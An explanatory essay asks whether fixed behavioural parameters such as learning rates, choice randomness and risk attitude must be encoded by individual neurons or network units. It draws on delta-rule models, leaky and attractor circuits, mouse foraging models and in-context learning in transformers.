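# Whether a fixed behavioural parameter needs to be encoded by any unit

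## What is a fixed behavioural parameter, and what would it mean for a unit to encode it?

A behavioural parameter is a constant in a mathematical model of how an agent behaves. The agent may be a person, an animal or an artificial neural network, and the constant may describe how fast it learns, how steeply it discounts delayed rewards, or how strongly it avoids gambles. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers estimate such constants from choices. Many of them also record activity in the agent's neurons or network units and look there for the quantities in their models. If an agent's choices fit a learning rate of 0.2, must some neuron or unit carry that value, or can the rate be a property of the whole system, as a pendulum has a period although no part of it stores that period?

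### A two-option task and the delta rule

Such models are usually applied to a choice between two slot machines. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses a version in which one machine pays out with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. A participant who knows neither probability makes 1,000 choices. A payout counts as 1, and no payout as 0.

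The delta rule, which psychologists also know as the Rescorla-Wagner rule, is a simple model of how the participant might learn. The learner keeps an estimate V of what each machine is worth. After each play it moves the estimate for the machine it has just played part of the way towards the outcome r:

V ← V + a(r − V)

The difference r − V is the prediction error, and a, a number between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. Suppose V = 0.5, the machine pays (r = 1), and a = 0.2. The error is 0.5, so V rises by a fifth of that, 0.1, to 0.6. If the next play pays nothing, the error is −0.6 and V falls to 0.48. For a learner with a = 0.8, the same two outcomes would raise V to 0.9 and then lower it to 0.18.

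Over those two plays V and the prediction error, r − V, kept changing, while a stayed the same. V and r − V are latent variables, quantities in the model that change from trial to trial and that nobody can observe directly in the choices; a is a behavioural parameter. Wilson and Collins recommend computing the latent variables trial by trial and testing whether brain signals or pupil size follow them. They write that if one takes the model seriously, these variables "should have some representation in the subjects' mind and brain". Researchers mostly use fitted parameters, by contrast, to compare people, for instance patients with matched controls.

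Three other parameters come up often:

- A discount rate is the rate at which a reward loses worth to the agent as the delay before it grows.
- A risk attitude is the agent's tendency to value a gamble below, at or above a sure payment equal to the gamble's average payout.
- Choice randomness is how often the agent picks the option it values less. In the common "softmax" formula a constant β controls it: with values of 0.6 and 0.4, an agent with β = 5 picks the better option about 73% of the time, and an agent with β = 1 only about 55%.

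### Units, weights and two meanings of "learning rate"

A unit is one neuron, biological or artificial, or one coordinate of a network's hidden state, the list of numbers the network carries forward from one moment to the next. Its activation is its activity at a given moment. Units affect one another through connections, each with a strength called its weight. A typical artificial unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. With incoming activations of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.4 and −0.2, the sum is 0.3. In a recurrent network, some connections form loops, so present activations depend on earlier ones and the network can retain some information about the past.

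During training, an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts each weight in the direction that improves performance, and one of its settings fixes the size of these adjustments. Engineers also call this setting the learning rate, which can be confusing because a trained network can keep learning after the optimiser has stopped.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Learning to reinforcement learn* with a recurrent network of 48 units. In one task, the network chose between two options whose payout probabilities changed during a 100-trial episode. They trained it on this task with an optimiser learning rate of 0.001, then froze its weights for the test, which amounts to a learning rate of zero. The network still adapted its choices to the changing payouts, because it received its last action and the resulting reward as inputs, and these changed its activations. To measure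 how fast it adapted, they fitted the delta rule to its choices, as a psychologist would with a person's.

What such a fit yields is an effective learning rate: the fraction of a prediction error by which the agent's behaviour shows its estimate to have moved. The optimiser's 0.001 scales changes to weights during training, and the effective rate scales changes to an estimate while the weights stand still, so there is no reason for the two numbers to agree. (In this network the effective rate was not even constant. It was higher in episodes where the payouts changed quickly.)

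*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the training of the weights the "outer loop" and the learning in the activations the "inner loop". Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016), in *RL^2*, describe the same arrangement, with the weights holding the learning algorithm and the activations holding its current state. By that description, V belongs in the activations. A constant a would seem to belong in the weights, as part of the algorithm, though the description doesn't rule out a network that also keeps a in an activation.

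Brains may have a similar division. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) trained mice to choose between two water spouts whose payout odds changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over many sessions, the mice got better at following the changes. They improved more slowly when the researchers used light to block an enzyme that synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, need in order to strengthen. Mice that were already expert did not need the region's plasticity to learn from trial to trial. The block affected only one form of plasticity in one region, so changes at other synapses may still contribute to this fast learning. In both mice and networks, the question about units and constants concerns the effective learning rate.

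### A fitted parameter is first of all a description

When researchers report that someone has a learning rate of 0.2, they usually mean that 0.2 is the value that makes the person's choices most probable under the model. This doesn't specify the mechanism that produces the choices. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* applied the same 21 models to recurrent networks and to 31 men, but a shared equation is no reason to infer that the two have the same parts. It is a further hypothesis, which could be false, that a single internal quantity corresponds to the fitted number.

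There is good evidence that a parameter's fitted value depends on more than the person. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave three learning tasks to the same 291 people, aged 8 to 30. The mean learning rate for positive outcomes was 0.22 in a task about which flower each of four butterflies preferred, where feedback was often misleading. It was 0.77 in a task where a coin sat in one of two boxes and the correct box switched without warning, and 0.07 in a task that paired pictures with buttons and gave reliable feedback. Part of this spread may come from the models, since the one for the button task had a separate working-memory component that could account for some of the quick learning. But Eckstein and colleagues also simulated agents that used identical parameters in every task, and their method detected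 far more consistency in those agents than in people.

They conclude that nobody can measure a person's "intrinsic learning rate". This makes it hard to treat a learning rate of 0.22 as a fixed trait stored in a particular place in the brain. Each person could still have an internal quantity that they set afresh for each task, and people with high rates in the butterfly task did tend to have somewhat higher rates in each of the other two tasks.

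A fitted value can also be wrong for the learner it describes. Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, fitted learning models to simulated behaviour and found that models which left something out could pass the standard tests of fit and still return biased parameters. In a simple case, Wilson and Collins simulated learners with a bias towards the left-hand option and fitted a model that had no term for that bias. This made the estimates of both learning rate and choice randomness less accurate. Anyone searching inside such a learner for the fitted value would be looking for a number that no part of it uses.

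### Three senses of "encodes"

Even if the fitted value is accurate and stable, whether a unit encodes it depends on what "encode" means. Neuroscientists tend to discuss this in terms of "representation", a word that "might mean something very different from one professor to another", as Konrad Kording remarks in Penn Today's *defining neural representation*. The word is used in at least three senses, and a unit can represent a constant in one sense but not in another.

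In one sense, a unit encodes a variable if its activity covaries with that variable within a single agent. For example, a neuron recorded over many trials may fire more when V is high. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, call this sensitivity and define it as I(s;r)/H(s), where s is the feature of interest and r is the neural response. The entropy H(s) measures how uncertain the feature's value is, and the mutual information I(s;r) measures how much of that uncertainty the response removes. A sensitivity of 1 means that the response determines the feature exactly, and 0 means that it provides no information about the feature. If s is a constant learning rate, it never varies within one agent, so the entropy and the mutual information are both zero and the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

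Encoding can also mean covariation across agents. A researcher records from many people or many networks and finds a unit or a brain region that is more active in the fast learners. The learning rate varies in such a sample, so a correlation is possible, but everything else that distinguishes fast learners from slow ones varies with it. Pohl and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which every ripe apple is red, so that a response to colour can be mistaken for a response to ripeness. The same could happen with learning rates. In Eckstein and colleagues' data, the main difference among participants was general engagement with the tasks, which accounted for a quarter of the variance, and the learning rate for positive outcomes rose with engagement in all three tasks. A brain signal that tracked only engagement could therefore correlate with the learning rate across people.

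In the most demanding sense, a unit encodes a parameter only if the system also uses the information the unit carries. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) argues that finding information in brain activity shows only that the information is present. Calling it a representation implies that other regions read it out, and that this affects later processing and ultimately behaviour. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports a similar "use criterion" that Harding proposed for language models, which requires the system to use the information its activations carry about a feature to perform its task. In addition to correlation and an effect on behaviour, *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) requires that removing the representation block the behaviour, and that the representation have a purpose that determines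 when it is in error.

According to Barack and Jaegle (2019), Brette accepts that neural activity corresponds to things in the world but denies that neural codes represent or cause anything, which would mean that no code can meet a causal requirement. They reply that he misdescribes the causal claims made by explanations that appeal to neural codes. The puzzle about constants does not depend on that dispute, because one can ask how a unit's activity affects behaviour without calling the activity a code.

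For a learning rate, "use" has a fairly exact meaning: the activity must scale the prediction error, as a does in the delta rule. Suppose a unit's activity stays at 0.2, and its circuit multiplies the prediction error by that activity and adds the product to V. An error of 0.5 takes V from 0.5 to 0.6, as before. A recording of the unit would show a flat line that correlates with nothing, but if an experimenter raised its activity to 0.4, the same outcome would take V from 0.5 to 0.7. This unit encodes the learning rate in the full sense, because its activity would differ if the rate were different, and later processing uses that difference. A unit that is more active in fast learners does not encode the rate in this sense if changing its activity has no effect on the update.

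### Where a parameter could reside

Nothing in the delta rule itself calls for a unit of this kind. The equation requires that something scale the error by 0.2, and there are several places where that something could be:

- A unit's activity, as in the circuit just described.
- A constant of the unit itself, such as the speed at which its activity fades once its input stops.
- The pattern of connections. A single weight of 0.2 between a unit that carries the prediction error and a unit that carries V would do the multiplication, and in a trained network the job may fall to many weights together.
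- The loop of agent and environment. Take a learner that jumps all the way to each outcome it sees (a = 1), in a setting that shows it only one outcome in five, at random. Starting from V = 0.5, after a payout it moves to 1 a fifth of the time and otherwise stays at 0.5, so that its average estimate is 0.6. A researcher who did not know which outcomes the learner had seen, and who looked only at averages, would report a learning rate of 0.2.

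## How can a network learn at a fixed rate if no unit stands for the rate?

Multiplying out the bracket in the delta rule, V ← V + a(r − V), and collecting the terms that contain V puts the rule in another form:

V ← (1 − a)V + ar

This is also the equation of a single unit with two connections. One runs from the unit back to itself and has weight 1 − a. The other brings in the outcome and has weight a. With a = 0.2, an activation of 0.5 rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 if the machine pays. If the next play pays nothing, the activation falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The delta rule gave the same values for these two outcomes.

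The unit's activation is V at every step, with no fixed component of 0.2 that a recording could detect. No unit carries the prediction error either, because the rearranged rule computes the new estimate without subtracting V from r.

Neuroscientists call this a leaky unit because some of its activation drains away at each step. Its retention, the share of an estimate that remains after one trial, is 1 − a. After n trials, (1 − a)ⁿ of the old estimate remains, so the half-life is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − a) trials, which is 3.1 for a = 0.2 and 13.5 for a = 0.05.

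The activation depends on the learning rate but doesn't encode it. After the first payout, the activation is 0.6 if a = 0.2 and 0.9 if a = 0.8, but later processing uses it as the worth of the machine, not as a rate. Later processing also couldn't recover the rate from V alone, because a learner with a = 0.5 that starts at 0.2 and sees a payout also arrives at 0.6.

In the delta rule one constant sets both weights, but in a network the two weights are separate numbers. Suppose the recurrent weight is 0.8 and the input weight is 0.3. If the machine always pays, the activation settles at 1.5 instead of 1. If the unit's starting activation is also 1.5 times as large as before, so are all its later activations. A later stage will still make the same choices if the weight it multiplies them by is reduced to two-thirds of its previous value. The recurrent weight therefore sets how fast this learner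 learns, and the input weight sets only the scale of its estimate.

The equivalence fails on trials when the participant does not play a machine. The delta rule leaves the estimate for that machine unchanged, but a leaky unit receives no input and loses a fifth of its activation, as if the participant had played the machine and won nothing. A network that follows the delta rule for two machines must be able to hold one estimate constant while it changes the other, which requires more than a leak.

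### Training can set the leak of a unit

Engineers have built networks in which the leak is a constant of each unit, separate from its connections. *Adaptive time scales in recurrent neural networks* (Quax, D'Asaro and van Gerven, 2020) describes a network in which each unit keeps a fraction 1 − α of its old firing rate and adds α times a function of its present input. This is the rearranged delta rule with α in place of a. (A similar equation with its own constant governs the unit's input current.) The constant α equals the length of a time step divided by the unit's time constant, which is the time its activity takes to decay to about 37% of its starting value.

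In many networks used in AI, α is 1, so a unit has no memory of its own past and earlier activity reaches it only through the recurrent weights. Quax and colleagues instead let the training algorithm adjust α alongside the weights. They generated data from networks with known constants and trained new networks to reproduce it. The new networks predicted the data better than standard ones, and the researchers could recover the time scales of the process that had generated it. Training can thus find a suitable rate, which then stays fixed in a unit's update equation whatever the unit's activity.

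Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 leaky neurons to switch between slow and fast rhythms on command. All neurons began with a time constant of 50 ms, and training then adjusted each neuron's constant separately. In the trained networks, a small group of neurons with short time constants dominated the fast rhythms, while many neurons shared in producing the slow ones. The constants therefore affected what the neurons did, but Yamaguti and Nakamura report that earlier theoretical work by Stern and colleagues found that different time constants don't necessarily make a network operate on different time scales, because the connections between neurons also shape the result.

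### A rate that neither of two units has

A two-unit network is enough to show how connections can do this. Let the units have activations x and y. Each has a weight of 0.5 to itself, receives the other's activation with a weight of 0.3, and receives the outcome with a weight of 0.1:

x ← 0.5x + 0.3y + 0.1r

y ← 0.3x + 0.5y + 0.1r

Suppose that later stages take the sum s = x + y as the worth of the machine. Adding the two lines gives

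s ← 0.8s + 0.2r

This is the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2. For example, if x = 0.4 and y = 0.1, the estimate is 0.5. After a payout, x becomes 0.33 and y becomes 0.27, and the estimate rises to 0.6, as the rule requires.

Neither unit's own constants show this rate. An experimenter who isolated one unit would find that it keeps half its activation from one trial to the next, and might infer a learning rate of 0.5. Cutting the connections between the units would produce a pair that does learn at 0.5. With the connections intact, the rate is one minus the sum of the self-weight and the cross-weight, so a self-weight of 0.7 with a cross-weight of 0.1 would also produce 0.2, as would two weights of 0.4.

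An eigenvector is a pattern of activity that the network's connections rescale without changing its shape, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which they rescale it. Here, equal activity in both units is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 0.8. Opposite activity is another, with an eigenvalue of 0.2, so any difference between x and y shrinks to under 1% of its size in three trials. The learning rate is one minus the eigenvalue of the pattern that later stages read. The rate shows in how x changes over time, but no momentary level of x corresponds to it. Once the difference between the units has faded, x equals half of s and therefore moves a fifth of the way to its resting level on each trial.

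With more units, the individual weights can be tiny. In a network of 100 units, for example, each unit can be connected to every unit, including itself, with a weight of 0.008, and to the outcome with a weight of 0.002. Their summed activity again follows s ← 0.8s + 0.2r. Removing any one unit raises the learning rate from 0.200 to 0.208, so all the units contribute equally to the rate.

### Choice randomness as the strength of a connection

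The same approach works for β, the constant in the softmax formula that sets how random choices are. With two options, A and B, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B))). A network can compute this with one choice unit that receives V_A with weight β and V_B with weight −β, sums them, and passes the sum through the S-shaped logistic function.

If the value difference is 0.25 and the readout weight is 2, the sum is 0.5 and the network chooses A with probability 0.62. Doubling the weight to 4 makes the sum 1 and the probability 0.73. The two value units have the same activations in both cases. A researcher who compared these activations in a cautious and an erratic chooser could not tell the agents apart, because the agents differ in the connections leading out of those units.

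As with the input weight of the leaky unit, only a product matters here, in this case the readout weight times the scale of the values. A network with values on a scale twice as large and a readout weight of 2 would choose exactly like the network with a weight of 4. A psychologist who fits β to choices therefore can't tell how much of it comes from the readout weight and how much from the scale of the values.

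### How feedback holds a value between trials

So far each step of the network has been one trial, but real neurons work on a much shorter time scale. According to Fee's MIT lecture *Neural Integrators* (2018), the activity of an isolated neuron decays with a time constant of 10 to 100 ms, while an animal may have to retain an estimate for many seconds before its next choice.

Feedback between neurons can make up for this loss. If v is the activity of a group of neurons, τ their individual time constant and λ the strength with which the group excites itself, then

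τ dv/dt = −v + λv + input

Without input, the activity decays at a rate of (1 − λ)/τ, so the time constant of the whole group is τ/(1 − λ). With τ = 100 ms, this is 1 second when λ = 0.9 and 10 seconds when λ = 0.99, although each neuron on its own would lose its activity within a fraction of a second. *Differences in temporal processing speeds between the right and left auditory cortex* (2022) derives the same relation and attributes the difference in speed between the two sides to the strength of their recurrent connections.

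When λ is exactly 1, feedback replaces whatever activity the neurons lose, so their activity stays where an input has put it. Fee illustrates this with two neurons that excite each other with a strength of one and have no connections to themselves. If both are equally active, each replaces what the other loses. Any difference between their firing rates dies away, so on a graph of one rate against the other, the pair's activity settles onto a straight line, called a line attractor. The pair can rest at any point on this line, which lets it store a graded quantity such as a value estimate. If λ is slightly below 1, the stored activity slowly leaks towards zero, and if λ is above 1, it grows.

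The best-studied biological example is the circuit that holds the eyes still. In goldfish, short bursts of firing trigger eye movements, and brainstem neurons add up these bursts and keep firing at a level that corresponds to the new eye position. Fee puts the circuit's time constant at about 30 seconds. If each neuron's own time constant is 100 ms, the feedback must be within about 0.3% of perfect balance. Reducing the feedback with a local anaesthetic makes the circuit leaky. Experimenters can also train the circuit to become leaky or unstable by moving the fish's visual surroundings as though its eyes were drifting.

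The training result shows that experience can reset a circuit's time constant, but Fee leaves open whether the learning alters synapses or the neurons' intrinsic properties. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* (2025) suggests that visual error signals sent to the cerebellum may drive the tuning. Whether synapses or intrinsic properties change, a signal would adjust the time constant from time to time, but no signal would be needed to maintain it between adjustments.

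A line attractor solves the problem of the unplayed machine because it can hold an estimate without loss. In the leaky unit, the leak is the learning rate. With a line attractor, something else must compute the prediction error and deliver it as an input, and the step size is how strongly that input changes the estimate. Any leak then causes additional forgetting. With a step size of 0.2 and a retention of 0.95, the estimate for a machine the participant has just played follows V ← 0.95V + 0.2(r − V), or 0.75V + 0.2r. It therefore loses a quarter of its old value per play, while an unplayed machine's estimate loses a twentieth.

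### Two circuits that forage alike

Pereira-Obilinovic, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Brain mechanism of foraging*, built two model circuits that learn in this way but store their values in entirely different places. The models were meant to explain how mice choose between two water spouts whose reward probabilities change every 40 to 100 trials. Once a reward becomes available at a spout, it stays there until the mouse collects it, so the mouse benefits from occasionally checking the spout with the lower probability. The median wait between trials was 5.79 seconds. Earlier recordings had found neurons in the mouse cortex that kept firing throughout such waits, at levels correlated with an option's value.

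Both circuits have a valuation network, which maintains an estimate for each spout, and an action-selection network, in which two groups of neurons compete until one wins. The connection from valuation to selection has a fixed weight. Together with the noise in the selection network and the scale of the values, this weight determines how random the choices are, much as the readout weight does in the softmax example.

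In the synaptic circuit the estimates sit in the connections. Each spout has its own group of valuation neurons, and the strength w with which the group excites itself changes once per trial. If the mouse has chosen spout A, the weight of group A follows

w_A ← φw_A + A_H × (reward − firing rate of group A)

and if it has chosen B, the weight of group A becomes φw_A. The constant A_H is the amplitude of synaptic plasticity, which Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues set to 0.12 for their simulated sessions. The forgetting factor φ is the share of a weight that survives a trial. They set it to 1, meaning no forgetting, in those simulations and estimated it from behaviour when they modelled mice.

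The choice determines which synapses change. When group A wins the competition, feedback from the selection network briefly raises the activity of the valuation neurons for A. A synapse changes only when the neurons on both sides of it fire well above their recent average, and the size of the change also depends on the prediction error, which the circuit can broadcast to all its neurons. The amplitude of 0.12 is therefore a property of how the synapses respond to these conditions, and no neuron has to fire at a level that represents it.

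The amplitude isn't quite the effective learning rate either, because a fixed constant in the plasticity rule produces an effective rate that rises with the estimate. Ignoring the weak inhibition between the groups, a group with background input 0.1 settles at a firing rate of 0.1/(1 − w). If w is 0.8, the firing rate is 0.5. A payout then produces an error of 0.5 and raises w by 0.06, which brings the firing rate to about 0.71, so the estimate, as measured by firing rate, moves by 43% of the error. If w is 0.5, the firing rate is 0.2, and a payout moves it by only about 6% of the error. Even so, when Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues fitted the circuit's choices with a variant of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that in this task amounts to a delta rule for each option, the fitted values closely followed the activity of the valuation neurons.

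The integrator circuit leaves its synapses unchanged and keeps the estimates in activity. Its valuation network has two line attractors, one per spout, embedded in the activity of a large population in which most neurons take part in both. If m is the position along the line for the chosen spout, then

dm/dt = (input along the line) − εm

where ε is the leak. After the outcome, the circuit receives an input proportional to the prediction error for 100 ms. The strength of this input, A_RPE, was 0.3 in the simulated sessions. The resulting step depends on the strength, the duration and how well the input lines up with the attractor. Twice the strength for 50 ms would have the same effect, and an input at an angle of 60 degrees to the line would move the estimate half as far. The learning rate that a psychologist would report comes from the product of all these, adjusted for how the circuit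 converts positions on the line into values between 0 and 1.

The neurons that deliver the error come closest to encoding the rate. If their firing reflects the strength, stronger firing for the same error produces a larger step. But they encode the product of strength and error rather than the strength alone. An error of 0.5 at strength 0.3 gives 0.15, as does an error of 0.25 at strength 0.6, and the valuation network responds identically to both.

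Forgetting in this circuit comes from the leak, and its rate is very sensitive to feedback strength. Suppose a mouse's choices showed a retention of 0.8 per trial, with 5.79 seconds between trials. The circuit would need a time constant of 26 seconds. By the feedback formula, neurons with a time constant of 100 ms could achieve this with a feedback strength of 0.9961. At 0.9923, retention would be 0.64. Reducing the feedback by less than half a percent would therefore raise forgetting from 20% to 36% per trial. This is a large difference in behaviour, but the change in feedback that caused it would be very hard to find by measuring individual connections.

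### What can tell the two circuits apart

Behaviour could not distinguish the two circuits. In simulated sessions, both adjusted to the changing payouts and divided their choices between the options roughly in proportion to the available rewards. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues then fitted simplified versions of both circuits to the choices of mice, alongside standard models such as the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Both circuits did about as well as the standard models on two measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. A learning rate that fits a mouse's choices well could therefore depend on either synaptic chemistry or the geometry of an input.

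Briefly disturbing the valuation neurons between trials would distinguish the synaptic circuit from the integrator circuit. The synaptic circuit returns to its earlier activity because its weights still store the value, whereas in the integrator circuit the disturbance can overwrite the estimate. Random pushes, or equal pushes to all neurons, had to be about three to five times stronger than a push along the attractor to do comparable damage to the integrator's estimate. Targeting only the 10% of neurons most involved in encoding one value achieved 83% of the change.

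Small random fluctuations in synaptic strength left the average values in the synaptic circuit intact, but they can upset the balance between feedback and decay in the integrator. The more values a circuit holds, the more likely it is that at least one will drift.

The two circuits also differ, more subtly, in how fast their activity fluctuates. In the synaptic circuit, a more valuable option has stronger recurrent connections, which make the group slower according to the feedback formula. If each neuron has the model's 10 ms time constant and inhibition is again left out, a weight of 0.5 gives the group a time constant of 20 ms and a weight of 0.8 gives 50 ms. In the integrator, speed does not depend on value. In earlier recordings from monkeys, neurons' time scales varied with value, which Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues count in favour of the synaptic circuit.

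They consider that circuit the more robust candidate. The integrator also requires an error signal that reaches different neurons depending on which option the animal chose, and they know of no evidence that dopamine neurons, the usual candidates for this signal, are arranged this way. But they studied integrators that were linear or nearly so, and they acknowledge that strong nonlinearities might make such circuits more stable.

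Other evidence points towards activity holding the values. Hattori and colleagues' expert mice learned from trial to trial without plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex, which is hard to explain if the synapses there store them. Bukwich, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive integration of time and reward explains value-sensitive foraging decisions*, studied mice deciding when to leave a patch with diminishing rewards. Models in which time and rewards push an accumulating quantity in opposite directions explained both the mice's decisions and the ramping activity in their frontal cortex. Leaving a patch is a different task from choosing between two spouts, so these results don't show which circuit mice use for the spouts, but they make integration in the cortex a serious possibility.

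Which circuit is right matters little to whether a unit encodes the learning rate. In both, the value estimate affects neural activity, so a neuroscientist could expect to find it there, while the learning rate depends on plasticity or on the effect of an input. Networks with gates, which are units whose activity multiplies what the network stores, can carry a rate as a signal, but neither of these circuits needs such a signal to learn.

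### The step size of a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, provide an example with a very different mechanism. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, such as words or pairs of numbers, and represents each as a list of numbers. It can adjust its predictions to examples in that sequence without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning.

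von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a single layer could do it. Their network sees several pairs of an input x and an answer y, where y = Wx for some hidden W, followed by a new x whose answer it must predict. A conventional program could start with W = 0 and improve it by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a quantity in the direction that reduces the error. With N examples and a step size of η, one step from zero makes W equal to η/N times the sum of all the products of y and x.

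A self-attention layer can produce the same prediction without storing W in any weight. For each example, it multiplies the example's x by the new x to obtain a score that measures how well they match. It then multiplies the example's y by that score, adds up the results, and passes the total through a projection matrix, a set of fixed weights that rescales it. If the projection multiplies by η/N, the output is exactly the prediction that one step of gradient descent would give. (The construction uses linear attention, which omits the softmax operation that ordinary transformers apply to the scores.)

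Suppose the hidden W is 2 and the examples are x = 1 with y = 2, and x = 0.5 with y = 1. The products of x and y sum to 2.5. With η = 0.8 and N = 2, the projection multiplies this sum by η/N = 0.4, so the layer predicts as though W were 1, half its true value. With a projection of 0.8, it would predict as though W were 2. The step size is in the projection rather than in the activations, which contain the examples, the scores and the predictions.

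Even that location is partly a convention. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that scaling up the weights that produce the scores and scaling down the projection by the same factor changes no prediction. The network's step size results from several matrices together. The effective learning rate also depends on the inputs. In the example, η was 0.8 and the average square of x was 0.625, so the effective rate was 0.5, and larger inputs would have made it larger.

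A construction shows only that suitable weights exist, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on many such tasks, usually with ten examples each, and compared it with a step of gradient descent whose η they had chosen for best performance. The two methods made almost the same predictions. After rescaling, the trained weights also matched the constructed ones, and a network with weights halfway between the two performed as well as either. On inputs larger than those used in training, both methods' errors grew similarly, as one would expect if the layer had a step size tuned to its training data.

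The resemblance was less exact in bigger networks. Those with several layers did better than plain gradient descent. To match a five-layer network, the researchers had to give each step its own learning rate and an additional constant that transformed the inputs. Networks with softmax attention matched the construction less closely. The researchers expected their results to explain only part of how large transformers learn in context.

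Later theory has described what determines the step size. *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, the optimal linear transformer takes one step of gradient descent from zero, with a step size that approaches 3/(2T) as T, the length of the longest training sequence, increases. Training on sequences of up to 300 tokens instead of 30 would reduce the step size from about 0.05 to about 0.005. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result by Ahn and colleagues in which the optimal transformer takes a preconditioned step, whose size can differ in each direction of the input, so a single learning rate would be a summary of a whole matrix.

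The step may not be fixed in trained softmax transformers. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) trained networks to classify examples into five categories and compared their outputs with those of explicit algorithms on 512 contexts. Trained linear attention resembled a step of gradient descent, while trained softmax attention resembled a context-adaptive step in a version of gradient descent that compares examples through a similarity function. If the size of the step is part of what adapts, the weights contain a rule for choosing the rate, and the rate used in a given context depends on activations. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) provides weights for another algorithm, which rescales each step by the size of the gradient, and notes that such a result shows only what transformers can express.

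The evidence is weaker for large language models and for learning from rewards. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, study models that improve their answers after seeing earlier attempts and their scores. They prove that attention with particular weights can combine the attempts in proportion to their rewards, much as a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm does. The match is in the direction of the change, and it is exact only under simplifying conditions. There is good evidence that training puts a step size into the weights of small linear transformers, but it remains uncertain whether a pretrained language model has one step size.

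## Where is the risk attitude of an agent that avoids risk?

"Risk-averse" describes only a pattern of choice, in which an agent values gambles below their average payout, whereas a learning rate corresponds to a specific step in a procedure, the updating of an estimate. Researchers measure risk aversion with the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent values as much as a given gamble. Suppose a gamble pays 100 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, so its average payout is 50. If an agent prefers the gamble to any sure payment below 25, and prefers any sure payment above 25 to the gamble, its certainty equivalent is 25. That makes the agent strongly risk-averse, but several unrelated mechanisms would produce the same number.

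### Two agents that value the gamble at 25

One agent learns what the gamble is worth by playing it. It follows the delta rule with two learning rates, 0.1 when the outcome is better than expected and 0.3 when it is worse. Suppose its estimate is 25. A win produces an error of 75 and raises the estimate by 7.5. A loss produces an error of −25 and lowers it by 7.5. Wins and losses are equally likely, so the estimate hovers around 25. At 50 it would gain only 5 from a win and lose 15 from a loss, and so would tend to fall. In general, the balance point for a gamble that pays 100 with probability p is where

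p × a₊ × (100 − V) = (1 − p) × a₋ × V

with a₊ for the rate after good surprises and a₋ for the rate after bad ones. Only the ratio of the rates matters. Rates of 0.05 and 0.15 would also give 25, with smaller swings around it.

Another agent knows the odds and does not learn. Its utility function, which gives the value it places on an amount of money x, is √x, so 100 units are worth 10 to it and nothing is worth 0. The gamble, an even chance of 100 or nothing, is worth 5 to it on average, the same as a sure 25. Because the function is curved, the first 50 units add 7.1 to the agent's utility and the next 50 add only 2.9.

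Small networks could implement both agents. For the learner, one unit can carry positive errors and another the size of negative errors, with connections to the value unit of 0.1 and −0.3. The risk attitude is the ratio of these two weights. For the other agent, a unit's response can rise with the square root of the amount, and the risk attitude is the shape of that curve. No unit's activity represents risk aversion in either network. An observer can't infer it from the value unit's activity of 25 either, because a learner with equal rates would also reach 25 for a gamble that pays 100 a quarter of the time.

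The two agents value this less generous gamble differently. The learner's estimate now settles at 10, because at that point a win raises it by 9, a loss lowers it by 3, and losses are three times as common as wins. The square-root agent computes an average utility of 2.5, which corresponds to a sure 6.25. If offered a sure 8 instead of the gamble, the learner would gamble and the square-root agent would take the 8. Their valuations also differ when we add 100 to both outcomes of the original gamble. The learner settles at 125, still 25 below the average, while the square-root agent's certainty equivalent is about 146, which is 4 below the average.

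### Other routes to the same number

Khaw, Li and Woodford trace risk aversion to noise in how the brain represents amounts. On their account, a person registers an amount imprecisely on a logarithmic scale and compensates by shifting each reading towards the amounts typical of the situation. Suppose the typical amount is 25 and the person halves each reading's distance from it on that scale. The amount 100 is four times 25, but the person typically perceives it as only twice 25, or 50. A 50% chance of 100 then seems worth half of 50, the same as a sure 25, even though the person values money in proportion to its amount and is trying to maximise the average payout.

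To the noisy agent, a 25% chance of 100 would seem worth 12.5, and so would a sure 6.25, so it matches the square-root agent on both gambles. The two agents differ when the noise changes. If a clearer display let the person keep three-quarters of each distance instead of half, the certainty equivalent of the original gamble would rise to about 40. A fixed utility function gives no reason to expect this change. The noisy agent's risk attitude comes from how variable the neural responses to an amount are and how strongly later stages correct for that variability, and no neuron has to signal either.

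Brains contain signals about risk, but these concern a different quantity from risk attitude. Kim, Hellrung and colleagues (2025), in *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error*, had 41 people rate cues and outcomes, and found that activity in the anterior insula, a fold of the cortex, tracked errors in predicting how risky an outcome was. *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex* describes neurons in monkeys that respond to how variable a reward is. This variability is a latent variable because it belongs to the option on offer and changes from trial to trial, whereas a risk attitude is how the agent responds to it.

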